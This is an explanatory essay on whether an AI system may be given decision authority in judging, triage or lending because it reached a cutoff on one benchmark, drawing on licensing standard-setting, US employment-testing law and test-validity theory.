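# Granting AI Systems Institutional Roles on a Single Benchmark Cutoff

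## What it means to give an AI system a role on one score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outside testers use to measure how well a system performs. The tasks might be multiple-choice questions about law, photographs to label, or patient histories to sort by urgency. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system got right. Somebody has to choose a cutoff, the lowest passing score, to turn that result into a pass or a fail. Institutions have long applied cutoffs to people in bar exams, medical licensing and hiring tests. They can also apply them to AI systems, and let a system judge disputes, sort patients or approve loans because it reached the cutoff on one benchmark.

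An institution that gives an AI system a role on the basis of one score grants it decision authority, which is permission to make decisions that bind people or directly affect them, with or without human review of each one. The institution confers this authority and can take it back. A score is a record of past performance on some tasks, so using it to justify granting authority requires an argument, which has more parts than it first appears to have.

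The word "benchmark" can obscure the difference between a test and the cutoff applied to it. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that includes data and a metric, which a research community shares in order to compare methods, but no pass mark. Yet people also use the word for the public ranking, and sometimes for the decision threshold itself, as the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate*. Keeping the cutoff out of the definition helps because the people who write the tasks and the people who set the pass mark often have different purposes.

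### Advising, deciding under review, deciding alone

Giving an AI system a role can mean one of three things. The system may only advise a person, who makes every decision and treats its output as one consideration. It may make decisions that a person reviews case by case before they take effect. Or it may decide alone, with people seeing its work only through appeals, spot checks and aggregate figures.

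A score does not determine which of these to grant. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent that does well on benchmarks still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this idea into a procedure for ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate each system once for what it can do and once for what the company will let it do. The capability rating sets the upper limit on permission. Within that limit, the reviewers weigh the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it, and who will answer for it. They can therefore allow an agent less freedom in a chemical plant than an equally capable one in a software repository, because engineers can reverse changes to code but not a command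 already sent to a chemical process.

Decision under review is the hardest grant to define. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) announced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. Under the procedure in the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both parties must opt in and confirm that the system has summarised their submissions accurately. The system then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it. The human's contribution depends on how closely they examine the draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how to detect overreliance in a text without obvious blunders.

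One way to sort the cases is by what happens if the reviewer does nothing. The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides autonomous clinical AI into levels in roughly this way. At the lowest level, the system offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a clinician must act to carry it out. At the middle level, the system initiates the step and gives the clinician an alert or a chance to override it. At the highest, the system starts managing the patient's care, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. (An editorial panel revised the taxonomy in May 2026 to sharpen its main categories, according to the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*: assistive, augmentative and autonomous.) "A doctor oversees every case" could describe any of these levels, but if a busy doctor doesn't respond, the process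 stops at the lowest level and continues at the highest.

The stakes differ with the job:

- **Judging.** A judge or arbitrator finds the facts, applies rules to them and issues a decision that binds the parties. A wrong decision harms the side that should have won, and in a criminal case it can imprison an innocent person. The idea is no longer far-fetched, since researchers have already put GPT-5 through a judging experiment.
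- **Triage.** Staff who cannot see every patient at once sort them by urgency. Rating a patient too low harms that patient, who waits while getting sicker; rating a patient too high harms whoever is next in the queue.
- **Credit approval.** A lender predicts whether an applicant will repay. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, and it rarely comes to light, because a loan that nobody made leaves no repayment record. A wrong approval costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they cannot carry.

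### The cutoff argument

Suppose a triage system scores 92 percent on a benchmark of patient histories, where the cutoff is 90. If a hospital concludes from this score alone that the system may do triage, it has given the system a role on one score.

1. **The score measures the competence named.** The 92 percent reflects clinical judgement, and not memory of published cases or a knack for spotting how question-writers phrase the right answer.
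2. **That competence carries over to the job.** A system that sorts tidy written histories well will also sort frightened people who leave things out.
3. **One number captures the errors that matter.** Sending home a patient with a heart attack and giving an urgent bed to one with heartburn may each cost the system one point, and that has to be acceptable.
4. **The test is large enough to tell.** If the true rate is 88 percent, a system will still reach 90 or better on a 100-case test about one time in three. That would be a false pass: a system that clears the cutoff although its true performance is below the required level.
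5. **The score keeps its meaning once authority depends on it.** Vendors who know that hospitals buy at 90 will work on getting to 90, and the score must still mean what it meant before they started.
6. **Competence is enough for authority.** A system that does the work well enough may, for that reason, make decisions about other people.

Therefore the system may hold the role.

Premises 1 to 5 are empirical, so evidence could support or refute each of them for a given test and job. Premise 3 also involves a value judgement, since someone has to decide which errors matter and how much, but whether the score tracks those errors is then a question of fact. Premise 6 is normative. It concerns who may decide for whom, which a better test would not settle. Human organisations reject this premise every day. As Zheng and colleagues observe, an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still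 need approval first.

The premises also all have to be true at once. An institution that is 90 percent sure of each of the five empirical premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 59 percent sure that all five are true. Real doubts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how an argument can be weak even when each premise seems solid.

The argument for granting a role on one score is strongest where the test and the job are nearly the same. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality such as intelligence that a tester can only infer. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, so if a program gets enough sums right, the claim that it can serve as a calculator needs little further support. "Legal competence" and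 "clinical judgement" are constructs, so test scores support claims about them less directly. According to the guide, people now take benchmark results as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without evidence that the proxy holds.

Premise 6 also has to justify more when the role grants more authority. It has to justify very little for a system that only advises, because a person keeps the authority. When a system decides alone, premise 6 has to justify all of that authority, and no reviewer is there to catch an error under premises 1 to 5 before it harms someone.

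### Compass and certificate

Benchmarks' record of success gives the cutoff argument some plausibility it doesn't deserve, as Koyejo explains. A benchmark can serve as a compass, showing which of two systems is better or whether a new version improves on the last, or as a certificate that a particular system is good enough to trust. A compass only has to rank systems correctly, whereas a certificate requires the score itself, the 92, to mean something.

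This rests on a distinction from evaluation theory that the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced in 1967 while writing about school curricula. Scriven (1972), in *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German translation of that essay, calls an evaluation formative when its results stay with the people developing a curriculum and help them improve it, and summative when it helps outsiders, such as school officials, decide whether the finished curriculum is worth buying. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat an analogy that Scriven took from Robert Stake, in which a cook tasting the soup is doing formative evaluation and guests tasting the same soup are doing summative evaluation. Clinton and Hattie argue that any test can serve either purpose, so no benchmark is inherently formative or summative. An institution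 has to show that the score supports its intended use.

Scriven's school official, though, asks whether the new curriculum is so much better than the alternatives that it justifies the expense. A defender of cutoffs could argue that a hospital likewise may not need to know whether a triage system is good in an absolute sense, only whether it is better than the overstretched nurse who does triage now. That is a fair point, and it changes what the hospital should measure. A ranking of AI systems against one another does not include the nurse, so the hospital would need to compare the nurse and the system on the same work, using the same scale.

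Mistakes in the two uses also harm different people. Developers who misread a benchmark while using it to guide their work waste a training run of their own. When an unready system passes a cutoff, Koyejo notes, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo infers that formative work can rely on a rough signal. But by Clinton and Hattie's account, Scriven considered it a fallacy to think formative evaluation may be less rigorous, since a bad mid-course correction sends the whole project the wrong way. Both agree that an outsider's decision needs strong evidence. A company can try a product on itself before launch, but a regulator has less room to experiment. The regulator must either demand better evidence in advance or keep the deployment limited and reversible, as Utah has tried to do with its AI prescription pilots.

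Models can keep their ranking on a new test even when their scores fall. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They collected new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions, and sampled 10,000 images. When they ran old and new models on both test sets, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new one, far more than chance could explain, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

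| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If a regulator had set a cutoff of 80 percent on the original photographs, every model that passed would have failed on the new ones, where the best score was about 72 percent. A buyer who only wanted one of the best models available would have made much the same choice with either set of photographs.

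Recht and colleagues doubted that scores fell because researchers had tuned their models to the old images, since later models, which had more opportunity for such tuning, lost less accuracy. They attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures, and found that they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in the replication. After their correction, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This is good news for the classifiers but less reassuring for anyone setting a cutoff on the score, because a careful team following the original procedure had still produced a test on which the same models scored more than ten points lower.

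Koyejo calls the experiment a proof of possibility; it does not prove that rankings always hold. The retest used new pictures for the same task. It did not examine what happens when only some developers train hard toward a test, which can directly change the models' ranking.

### Necessary, sufficient, or useful for screening

People who argue about cutoffs often defend one of three claims and attack another. The first is that passing is necessary, so no system below the cutoff may hold the role. The second is that passing is sufficient, so any system at or above the cutoff may hold it. The third is only that the cutoff is useful for screening, because it cheaply removes weak candidates before anyone pays for a closer evaluation.

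The claim that passing the cutoff is sufficient for the role is false if even one system passes and can't do the job. It is also the only claim that depends on all six premises of the cutoff argument. The claim that passing is necessary is false if some low scorer would do the job well, which is quite possible when the benchmark is broad and the job is narrow. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that is not very capable can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. A cutoff can still be useful as a screen despite both kinds of mistake, provided that scores have some relation to later performance and the benefit of less testing outweighs the loss of the good candidates it rejects.

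The ExxonMobil procedure shows that an institution can accept one claim and reject another without contradiction. Its capability ceiling is a necessary condition, while its authors deny that capability is sufficient for permission. (Their reviewers judge capability from what a system can be seen to do, not from a benchmark score.)

Practitioners seem to reason similarly. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them, and found that a low score was more likely to disqualify a model than a high score was to qualify it. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A research scientist on the product side reported getting nervous when colleagues thought a benchmark result made something ready to launch. The sample was small, mostly male and entirely in the United States, so the interviews are better evidence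 of how practitioners reason than of how common these views are.

Official guidance leans toward using automated benchmarks for screening. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says such tests are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends automated evaluations as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. This advice has a practical weakness, because automated tests are cheaper than human review. An institution that runs the tests but never gets round to the review has treated the cutoff as sufficient, whatever its written policy.

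## How cutoffs are set and defended in professional exams and hiring tests

Licensing boards and employers had to defend their pass marks long before anyone set one for an AI system. Boards have developed methods for setting pass marks, and US courts have rejected some pass marks that nobody could link to the job. An institution that wants to grant an AI system a role based on a test score can use the boards' methods, but they depend on assumptions about who is taking the test.

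### A rank or a level

The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment* distinguishes norm-referenced tests, which compare a student with a large group of students, from criterion-referenced tests, which compare the student with a predetermined standard. The same distinction applies to cutoffs. Passing the top 60 of 100 candidates is norm-referenced, while passing everyone with at least 134 right answers out of 200 is criterion-referenced, provided that somebody chose 134 because the work requires it.

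Norm-referenced cutoffs, which pass candidates by rank, suit an employer with ten vacancies and two hundred applicants. They work badly for a licensing board because they would pass unsafe candidates in a weak year and fail capable ones in a strong year. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, therefore treat criterion-referenced methods, which compare each candidate with a fixed standard, as the most appropriate for credentials. A hospital that buys whichever triage system tops a leaderboard has applied a norm-referenced cutoff, and if all the systems are poor, the best one may still be dangerous.

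According to Margolis and colleagues, licensing exam scores are meant to show that a candidate has reached minimum competence. Test designers do not build these pass/fail exams to predict success on the job or to distinguish among people who have already qualified. So if an AI system outscores 90 percent of candidates on a bar exam, it doesn't follow that it would be a better lawyer than 90 percent of them.

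### Working out an Angoff cutoff

Licensing and certification boards most often set cutoffs with some version of the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A board gathers a panel of judges who know the work, and they agree on a description of the minimally competent candidate, someone only just good enough to practise. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the average of these sums across the panel is the recommended cutoff.

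Here is an invented example, with three judges and a five-question exam for triage nurses:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a stroke | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Decide which of two patients goes first | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Work out a dose | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Spot a rare drug interaction | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Apply the consent rules | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
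| **Sum** | 3.40 | 3.70 | 2.95 | **3.35** |

The cutoff is 3.35 right answers out of 5, or 67 percent. Scores are whole numbers, so the board has to round. If the average estimates are accurate and the answers are independent of one another, the borderline candidate passes about 46 percent of the time if the board requires four right answers and about 81 percent if it requires three. Rounding hardly matters on an exam of realistic length. With 200 questions of the same average difficulty, the cutoff would be 134.

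Disagreement among the judges matters more. Judge C alone would have set the cutoff at 59 percent and Judge B at 74. The standard error of the panel's average is about 4 percentage points, or nearly nine questions on the 200-question exam. This measures how far the cutoff would typically move if the board convened a different panel. Margolis and colleagues recommend that boards with enough money repeat the exercise with other panels to find out how precise their cutoff is.

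Judges reportedly find the task hard. They may expect too much if they qualified long ago and have forgotten how little a newcomer knows, or too little if they don't realise how intensively candidates cram. Some boards therefore add a check called the Hofstee method, in which judges state the lowest and highest failure rates and cutoffs they would accept. The NBCRNA, which certifies nurse anaesthetists, used both methods for its exams. The Hofstee method brings back a little norm-referencing because judges consider how many people will fail.

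An Angoff judge estimates how a borderline candidate *would* answer, not how one should, so the cutoff depends partly on how people perform. The judges gave the drug interaction question 0.40 because they have met new nurses and know that many miss it. An AI system might find that question trivial, put the wrong patient first, and still score four out of five. The 67 percent cutoff has no clear meaning for a candidate with that pattern of strengths, because no judge was picturing one.

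### A fair procedure, and no true number

In 1993, Gregory Cizek, a specialist in educational measurement, compared standard setting to due process in law, a view that the training module *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) describes as gaining ground. On this view, standard setting is "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number, rather than a search for a true line between competence and incompetence. Two competent panels can therefore reach different cutoffs without either having made a mistake.

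Critics have called such cutoffs arbitrary. Margolis and colleagues partly agree, since no statistic can settle how much competence is enough, but they reply that an arbitrary standard need not be capricious. They follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane in splitting the justification into two assumptions. The descriptive assumption is that the passing score corresponds to a particular level of performance, and the policy assumption is that this level is the right one for the decision. Evidence can test the descriptive assumption, but the policy assumption also depends on what the institution values, including how it weighs passing an incompetent candidate against excluding a competent one.

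California lets the passing score vary for one licensing exam and fixes it for another. Its regulation for court reporters requires the Angoff method and allows passing scores to "vary moderately with changes in test composition", according to the Court Reporters Board of California's *Criterion Referenced Passpoint Setting*. For nursing-home administrators, California's *Health and Safety Code section 1416.34* fixes the passing score at 75 percent. If next year's questions are harder, the Angoff cutoff can fall to match, while the 75 percent cutoff becomes harder to reach. A fixed percentage on an AI benchmark has the same defect, as the lower scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test illustrate.

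The main American guide to setting and defending cutoffs is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the national associations for education research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Under the 2014 edition, as Margolis and colleagues summarise it, a board should base the cutoff on the competence that practice requires, not on the pass rate it would like or the market for practitioners. Margolis and colleagues also cite a 1989 finding that boards often lowered licensing cutoffs where there were too few professionals to meet demand. Hospitals short of triage nurses would have the same reason to lower the cutoff for an AI triage system.

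*Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) reprints the 1999 edition's standards for justifying a cutoff. (The 2014 edition numbers its standards differently.) Standard 4.19 requires that the "rationale and procedures used for establishing cut scores should be clearly documented". Standard 4.20 calls for "sound empirical data concerning the relation of test performance to relevant criteria" where feasible. Standard 2.15 calls for an estimate of how many test-takers would land in the same category if they took the test twice. A hospital that requires 90 percent because 90 is a round number meets none of these standards.

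The 2014 edition gives its clearest advice on single-score decisions to schools, which should also consider other relevant information before making a decision with a major effect on a student. In licensing, however, failing the exam can by itself keep a candidate out. The protection against relying on the score alone is that candidates must also meet other requirements to get a license.

### What US law asks of a hiring cutoff

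Professional standards are voluntary, but an American employer may have to defend a cutoff in court under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required workers who wanted to transfer out of its lowest-paid department to have a high-school diploma or pass two general aptitude tests. That department was the only one where it had employed Black workers. The company set the passing scores at roughly the national median for high-school graduates without showing that the jobs required scores that high, and people it had hired before the requirements existed were doing those jobs satisfactorily.

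The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. An employer whose requirement disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that the requirement relates to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. The Court wrote that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) likewise asks whether AI screening software measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

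In 1978, the EEOC, Civil Service Commission, Department of Justice and Department of Labor turned this into common guidance, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the Guidelines, a pass rate for one group below 80 percent of the majority group's rate is usually a sign of disparate impact. According to Section 5H, as it stands in the Code of Federal Regulations, cutoffs should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force".

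Koyejo holds that a benchmark needs less evidence to serve as a compass, ranking AI models on one kind of task, than to serve as a certificate. Under the neighbouring section, 5G, evidence good enough for a pass/fail screen may be too weak for ranking applicants. These claims seem to conflict, but they are compatible because they concern different rankings. Koyejo's claim is only about the order of models on one kind of task, while an employer who hires from the top down assumes that a higher test score means better work all the way up the scale.

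*Lanning v. SEPTA* shows how strictly a court can examine a cutoff. SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, required applicants to its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60 percent of men passed, compared with about 12 percent of women. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that showing that fitter officers perform better was not enough to defend the cutoff, which had to reflect the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. The case went back to the trial court, which sided with SEPTA again, and in 2002 the appeals court upheld the running test. The evidence showed that people who passed the run succeeded on SEPTA's job standards 70 to 90 percent of the time, while those who failed it succeeded 5 to 20 percent of the time.

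The second ruling let SEPTA turn away a few people who could have done the job, so "minimum" did not mean a level below which nobody could succeed. The ruling also suggests what evidence for an AI cutoff would look like. Someone would have to try systems from both sides of the cutoff on realistic work and find a large difference in performance. An institution that tries only the systems that passed cannot learn whether they do better than those that failed.

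New York's teacher-certification exam fared worse in a case that began in 1996. Teachers could work on temporary licences but lost their positions if they never passed, so the court in *Gulino v. Board of Education* treated the exam as an employment test. According to Margolis and colleagues, the court required a suitable job analysis, competent test development, content related to the job, content representative of the job, and a passing score that selects competent applicants. The test company had not started from an analysis of what teachers do. It had tried out questions on college students instead of working teachers, and had set the passing score without defining minimum competence. The court found a violation of Title VII.

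The court later accepted a revised exam centred on reading and writing, although its own expert objected for almost the same reasons as before. Margolis and colleagues suspect that the judge simply found it obvious that every teacher needs literacy. If so, the ruling is a slightly worrying precedent for AI, because a benchmark full of legal questions will look obviously relevant to legal work whether or not anyone has analysed the job.

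These rules protect job applicants, and only when a requirement disproportionately affects protected groups. They apply to an AI system that screens people for work. They don't protect patients triaged by an AI system, and nobody can use *Lanning* to challenge a hospital for setting its triage software's cutoff too low. But the kind of justification that courts have demanded carries over to those cases.

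### How far the rules are still enforced in 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this part of the law, though the law remains. Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, directs the EEOC to drop disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination instead, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains.

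In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office considers selection procedures, including aptitude tests, "presumptively job-related". Under that view, employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job. This reverses the burden in *Griggs*, where the employer had to show the link. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies replied that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

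Federal agencies have begun to drop the Guidelines. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its rules on 31 July 2026, though agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis. The EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its version, effective January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply theirs, according to the National Law Review. The proposal was under White House review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

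Withdrawing the Guidelines would leave disparate-impact law in place. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that its power to make binding regulations under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the Guidelines were always an interpretation of the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency cannot repeal a statute or overrule *Griggs*. The employment firm Littler points out that claims remain available under both federal and state law. A rejected applicant can still sue an employer over an unexplained cutoff, though the employer now has less reason to worry about a federal investigation.

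### What a licence demands besides the exam

Credentialing boards commonly set several requirements and insist on every one of them, as Cizek, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*, explain. They treat the exam cutoff as necessary, then, but not as sufficient. The other requirements vary by profession, but these are typical of medicine and law:

| Requirement | What it adds that a score cannot |
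|---|---|
| Accredited education | Years of work on matters the exam never reaches, in front of many teachers |
| Supervised practice | A record with real patients or clients, while someone more experienced can step in |
| Character review | Evidence of honesty from past conduct, as opposed to knowledge of the ethics rules |
| Defined scope | Limits on which tasks the holder may do, for whom, and how independently |
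| Continuing education | Some assurance that competence has kept up with the field |
| Discipline and revocation | A place to complain, a reason to take care, and a way to end the authority |

Some of these parts make up for the weaknesses of others. Margolis and colleagues observe that training programmes earn tuition from their students, which gives them a reason to keep weak ones, so an independent exam is a useful check on the degree. The degree and the supervised years cover what a few days of questions leave out. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, presents a proposal to license clinical AI that copies most of this structure. Discipline is one of the harder parts to copy. A board can stop further harm by suspending an AI system, but the threat of suspension affects mainly the company that sells it, whereas a doctor who might lose a licence has a livelihood to protect.

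It would be wrong to treat the full licence as the minimum, though. Many certifications require no particular education or experience before the exam, so people sometimes earn a credential mostly by passing a test. Professions have also used licensing to keep competitors out. North Carolina's dental board ordered teeth-whitening kiosks to stop work, and the Federal Trade Commission ruled against the board, noting that unlicensed staff did the same procedure in dentists' own offices. A profession facing competition from AI systems would have a similar motive to demand every item in the table, whether or not it made anyone safer.

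### The case for a bright line

Despite their drawbacks, simple cutoffs are attractive partly because they cost less. A panel meets for a day or two to set the number, and a clerk can then apply it to thousands of candidates. A committee that weighed each candidate's whole record would cost far more, and would still have to decide how strong a record is enough to pass.

With a published cutoff, candidates also know in advance what score they need, and developers of AI systems could plan and spend accordingly. A rejected candidate can check the arithmetic, which is impossible with a committee's overall impression.

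Cutoffs are also defended on grounds of equality, since everyone faces the same one regardless of connections. Courts have taken this seriously even when considering exceptions. In a 2010 case that Margolis and colleagues describe, West Virginia's bar examiners gave a candidate with a reading disability 50% extra time, and the candidate sued for double time. The court refused, reasoning that more time than the disability required would give the candidate an advantage over other applicants.

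Defenders of fixed cutoffs can also argue that discretion attracts lobbying. Experienced practitioners may want a high standard that limits competition, while educators may want a low one that makes their programmes look good. With a fixed cutoff, neither group can argue over individual cases. The same would hold for a vendor with a large sales team and a hospital administrator eager to buy. This is probably the best reason to want a cutoff for AI systems, since without one, approval may in practice depend on salesmanship.

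But lobbyists can still try to influence the cutoff before the board adopts it, or the difficulty of the questions, which outsiders notice less. A fixed cutoff also needs rules about retakes. If a triage system that falls short of the required level has a one-in-three chance of passing anyway, three attempts on fresh cases raise its chance of passing at least once to about 70 percent. California requires nursing-home administrators who fail three times to get more training before they try again. An AI vendor could make three attempts in one afternoon by entering near-identical versions of the same product.

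A cutoff has all these advantages whether passing it is sufficient for the role or only necessary. An institution can cheaply and without favouritism refuse every system that scores below a published cutoff, and still require more of the systems that score above it.

### What a human pass takes for granted

An exam samples a small part of what a professional must be able to do. A medical exam may test whether a candidate knows which drug suits a described patient, but not whether they can notice that the patient is confused, remember what a colleague said an hour ago, or stop and ask for help when something seems wrong. Boards can leave these abilities out because people who pass usually have them from ordinary life and from the years of training that the licence separately requires.

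A board can infer more from a human's pass than the exam tested. Suppose that 95 of every 100 nurses who pass a triage exam can also tell when a patient is leaving something out, though the exam doesn't test this. That figure comes from long experience with nurses, and a board that sees a passing score is relying on that experience whether it realises it or not. An AI system with the same score has not had the same life or training, so the board can't use the record of human nurses to tell whether the system has the untested ability. This is the main reason a human pass mark does not transfer to a machine, even when the machine sits the same paper.

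A defender of the cutoff argument can reasonably reply that AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, so a pass is some evidence of untested skill. But this pattern has been observed only among tested skills, and it may not extend to the ones that exams skip. Someone would have to show that it does for AI systems on the job, as experience has shown for nurses.

An AI system also does not have to resemble a human professional in every respect. Margolis and colleagues describe a 2014 ruling that a chiropractic college had to give a visually impaired student a sighted assistant to read and interpret X-rays. On that reasoning, a practitioner can lack an ability that the work requires if somebody else reliably supplies it. A hospital could do the same for a triage system by having a nurse watch for patients who seem confused. The hospital can only cover gaps it knows about,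 but a tester can look for them by running an AI system through 50,000 cases, far more than a board could give a nurse. Those cases can include plain situations that no exam-writer would think to put to a human.

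## Whether the score measures the competence the role needs

An institution testing an AI system has no record like the one boards have for nurses, so it needs direct evidence for premise 1, that the score measures the competence named. Psychologists also test for qualities that nobody can observe directly, so they have worked since the 1950s on how to support claims like this.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

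The psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them. He rejected the common practice of treating validity as a fixed property of a test. On his definition, the same score can support one conclusion and not another. If a system correctly answers 90 percent of multiple-choice questions on the law of evidence, that is good evidence that it can recall the rules, weaker evidence that it could advise a trial lawyer, and almost no evidence that it could run a trial.

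Messick described two ways an interpretation of a test score can fail. The test may leave out part of the construct, like a driving test that never includes a junction. Or the scores may depend on something outside the construct, as when a slow typist runs out of time on a history exam.

Michael Kane, whose work on passing scores also guides licensing experts, gave testers a way to put this into practice. They write out every step from the candidate's performance to the final decision, then look hardest for evidence against the steps that seem weakest. The cutoff argument is a series of such steps, and premise 1 is the step from the benchmark score to a named competence. Nobody can judge whether a benchmark is valid without specifying which competence it should measure and for which role.

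### Gathering evidence about a test of judging

A court that wants to know whether a benchmark measures competence at judging could begin with content evidence, which comes from comparing the benchmark's tasks with the work. A trial judge often has to decide which witness to believe before applying any law. A benchmark that supplies settled facts does not test that skill, so even a perfect score would not show how well the system weighs testimony.

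Convergent evidence comes from other tests of the same competence, which should give similar results. For AI and law, they sometimes don't. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, describe two 2025 studies that both included GPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5. In one, the best models correctly answered more than 80 percent of nearly 5,000 Portuguese legal questions. In the other, researchers gave models hypothetical disputes and asked which party should win. The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and some did so on up to half of the questions. These models are now old, but a court that had seen only the first study would have overestimated them.

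Discriminant evidence is evidence that the score does not simply track some other quality. Posner observed in a 2026 lecture that AI systems write polished opinions that are hard to tell from human ones, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. If graders mark written judgments, they may give some of the marks for the prose. The court could check by giving graders the same ruling in plain and polished versions. If the polished version scores much higher, the benchmark partly measures writing ability.

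Predictive evidence links the score to the candidate's later work. The court might ask whether appeal courts reverse high-scoring systems less often than low-scoring ones. Forecasting what other judges will do is a different skill, and a system could be good at it without being able to judge cases well. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, had four leading models forecast every case argued on the merits in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models were surprisingly accurate on some aspects of the decisions, though the usual metrics overstated their performance.

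### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Few institutions will gather all this evidence themselves, so it matters how much of it benchmark developers provide. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of language-model benchmarks. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model reduced them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445, and recorded how each benchmark's developers defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

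| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared scores with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

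Nearly half of the definitions were of contested qualities, such as "harmlessness", and only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. The 53.4 percent is a generous count because it includes authors who only suggested that their design was closer to what users want.

Weak sampling can undermine a benchmark even when everyone agrees on what it should measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students can't use calculators. A benchmark that reuses those questions can't measure how well a model handles harder arithmetic. A benchmark built from law-school exam questions might have the same problem, because professors write facts that raise the issues they taught and leave out most of the irrelevant detail in a real case file.

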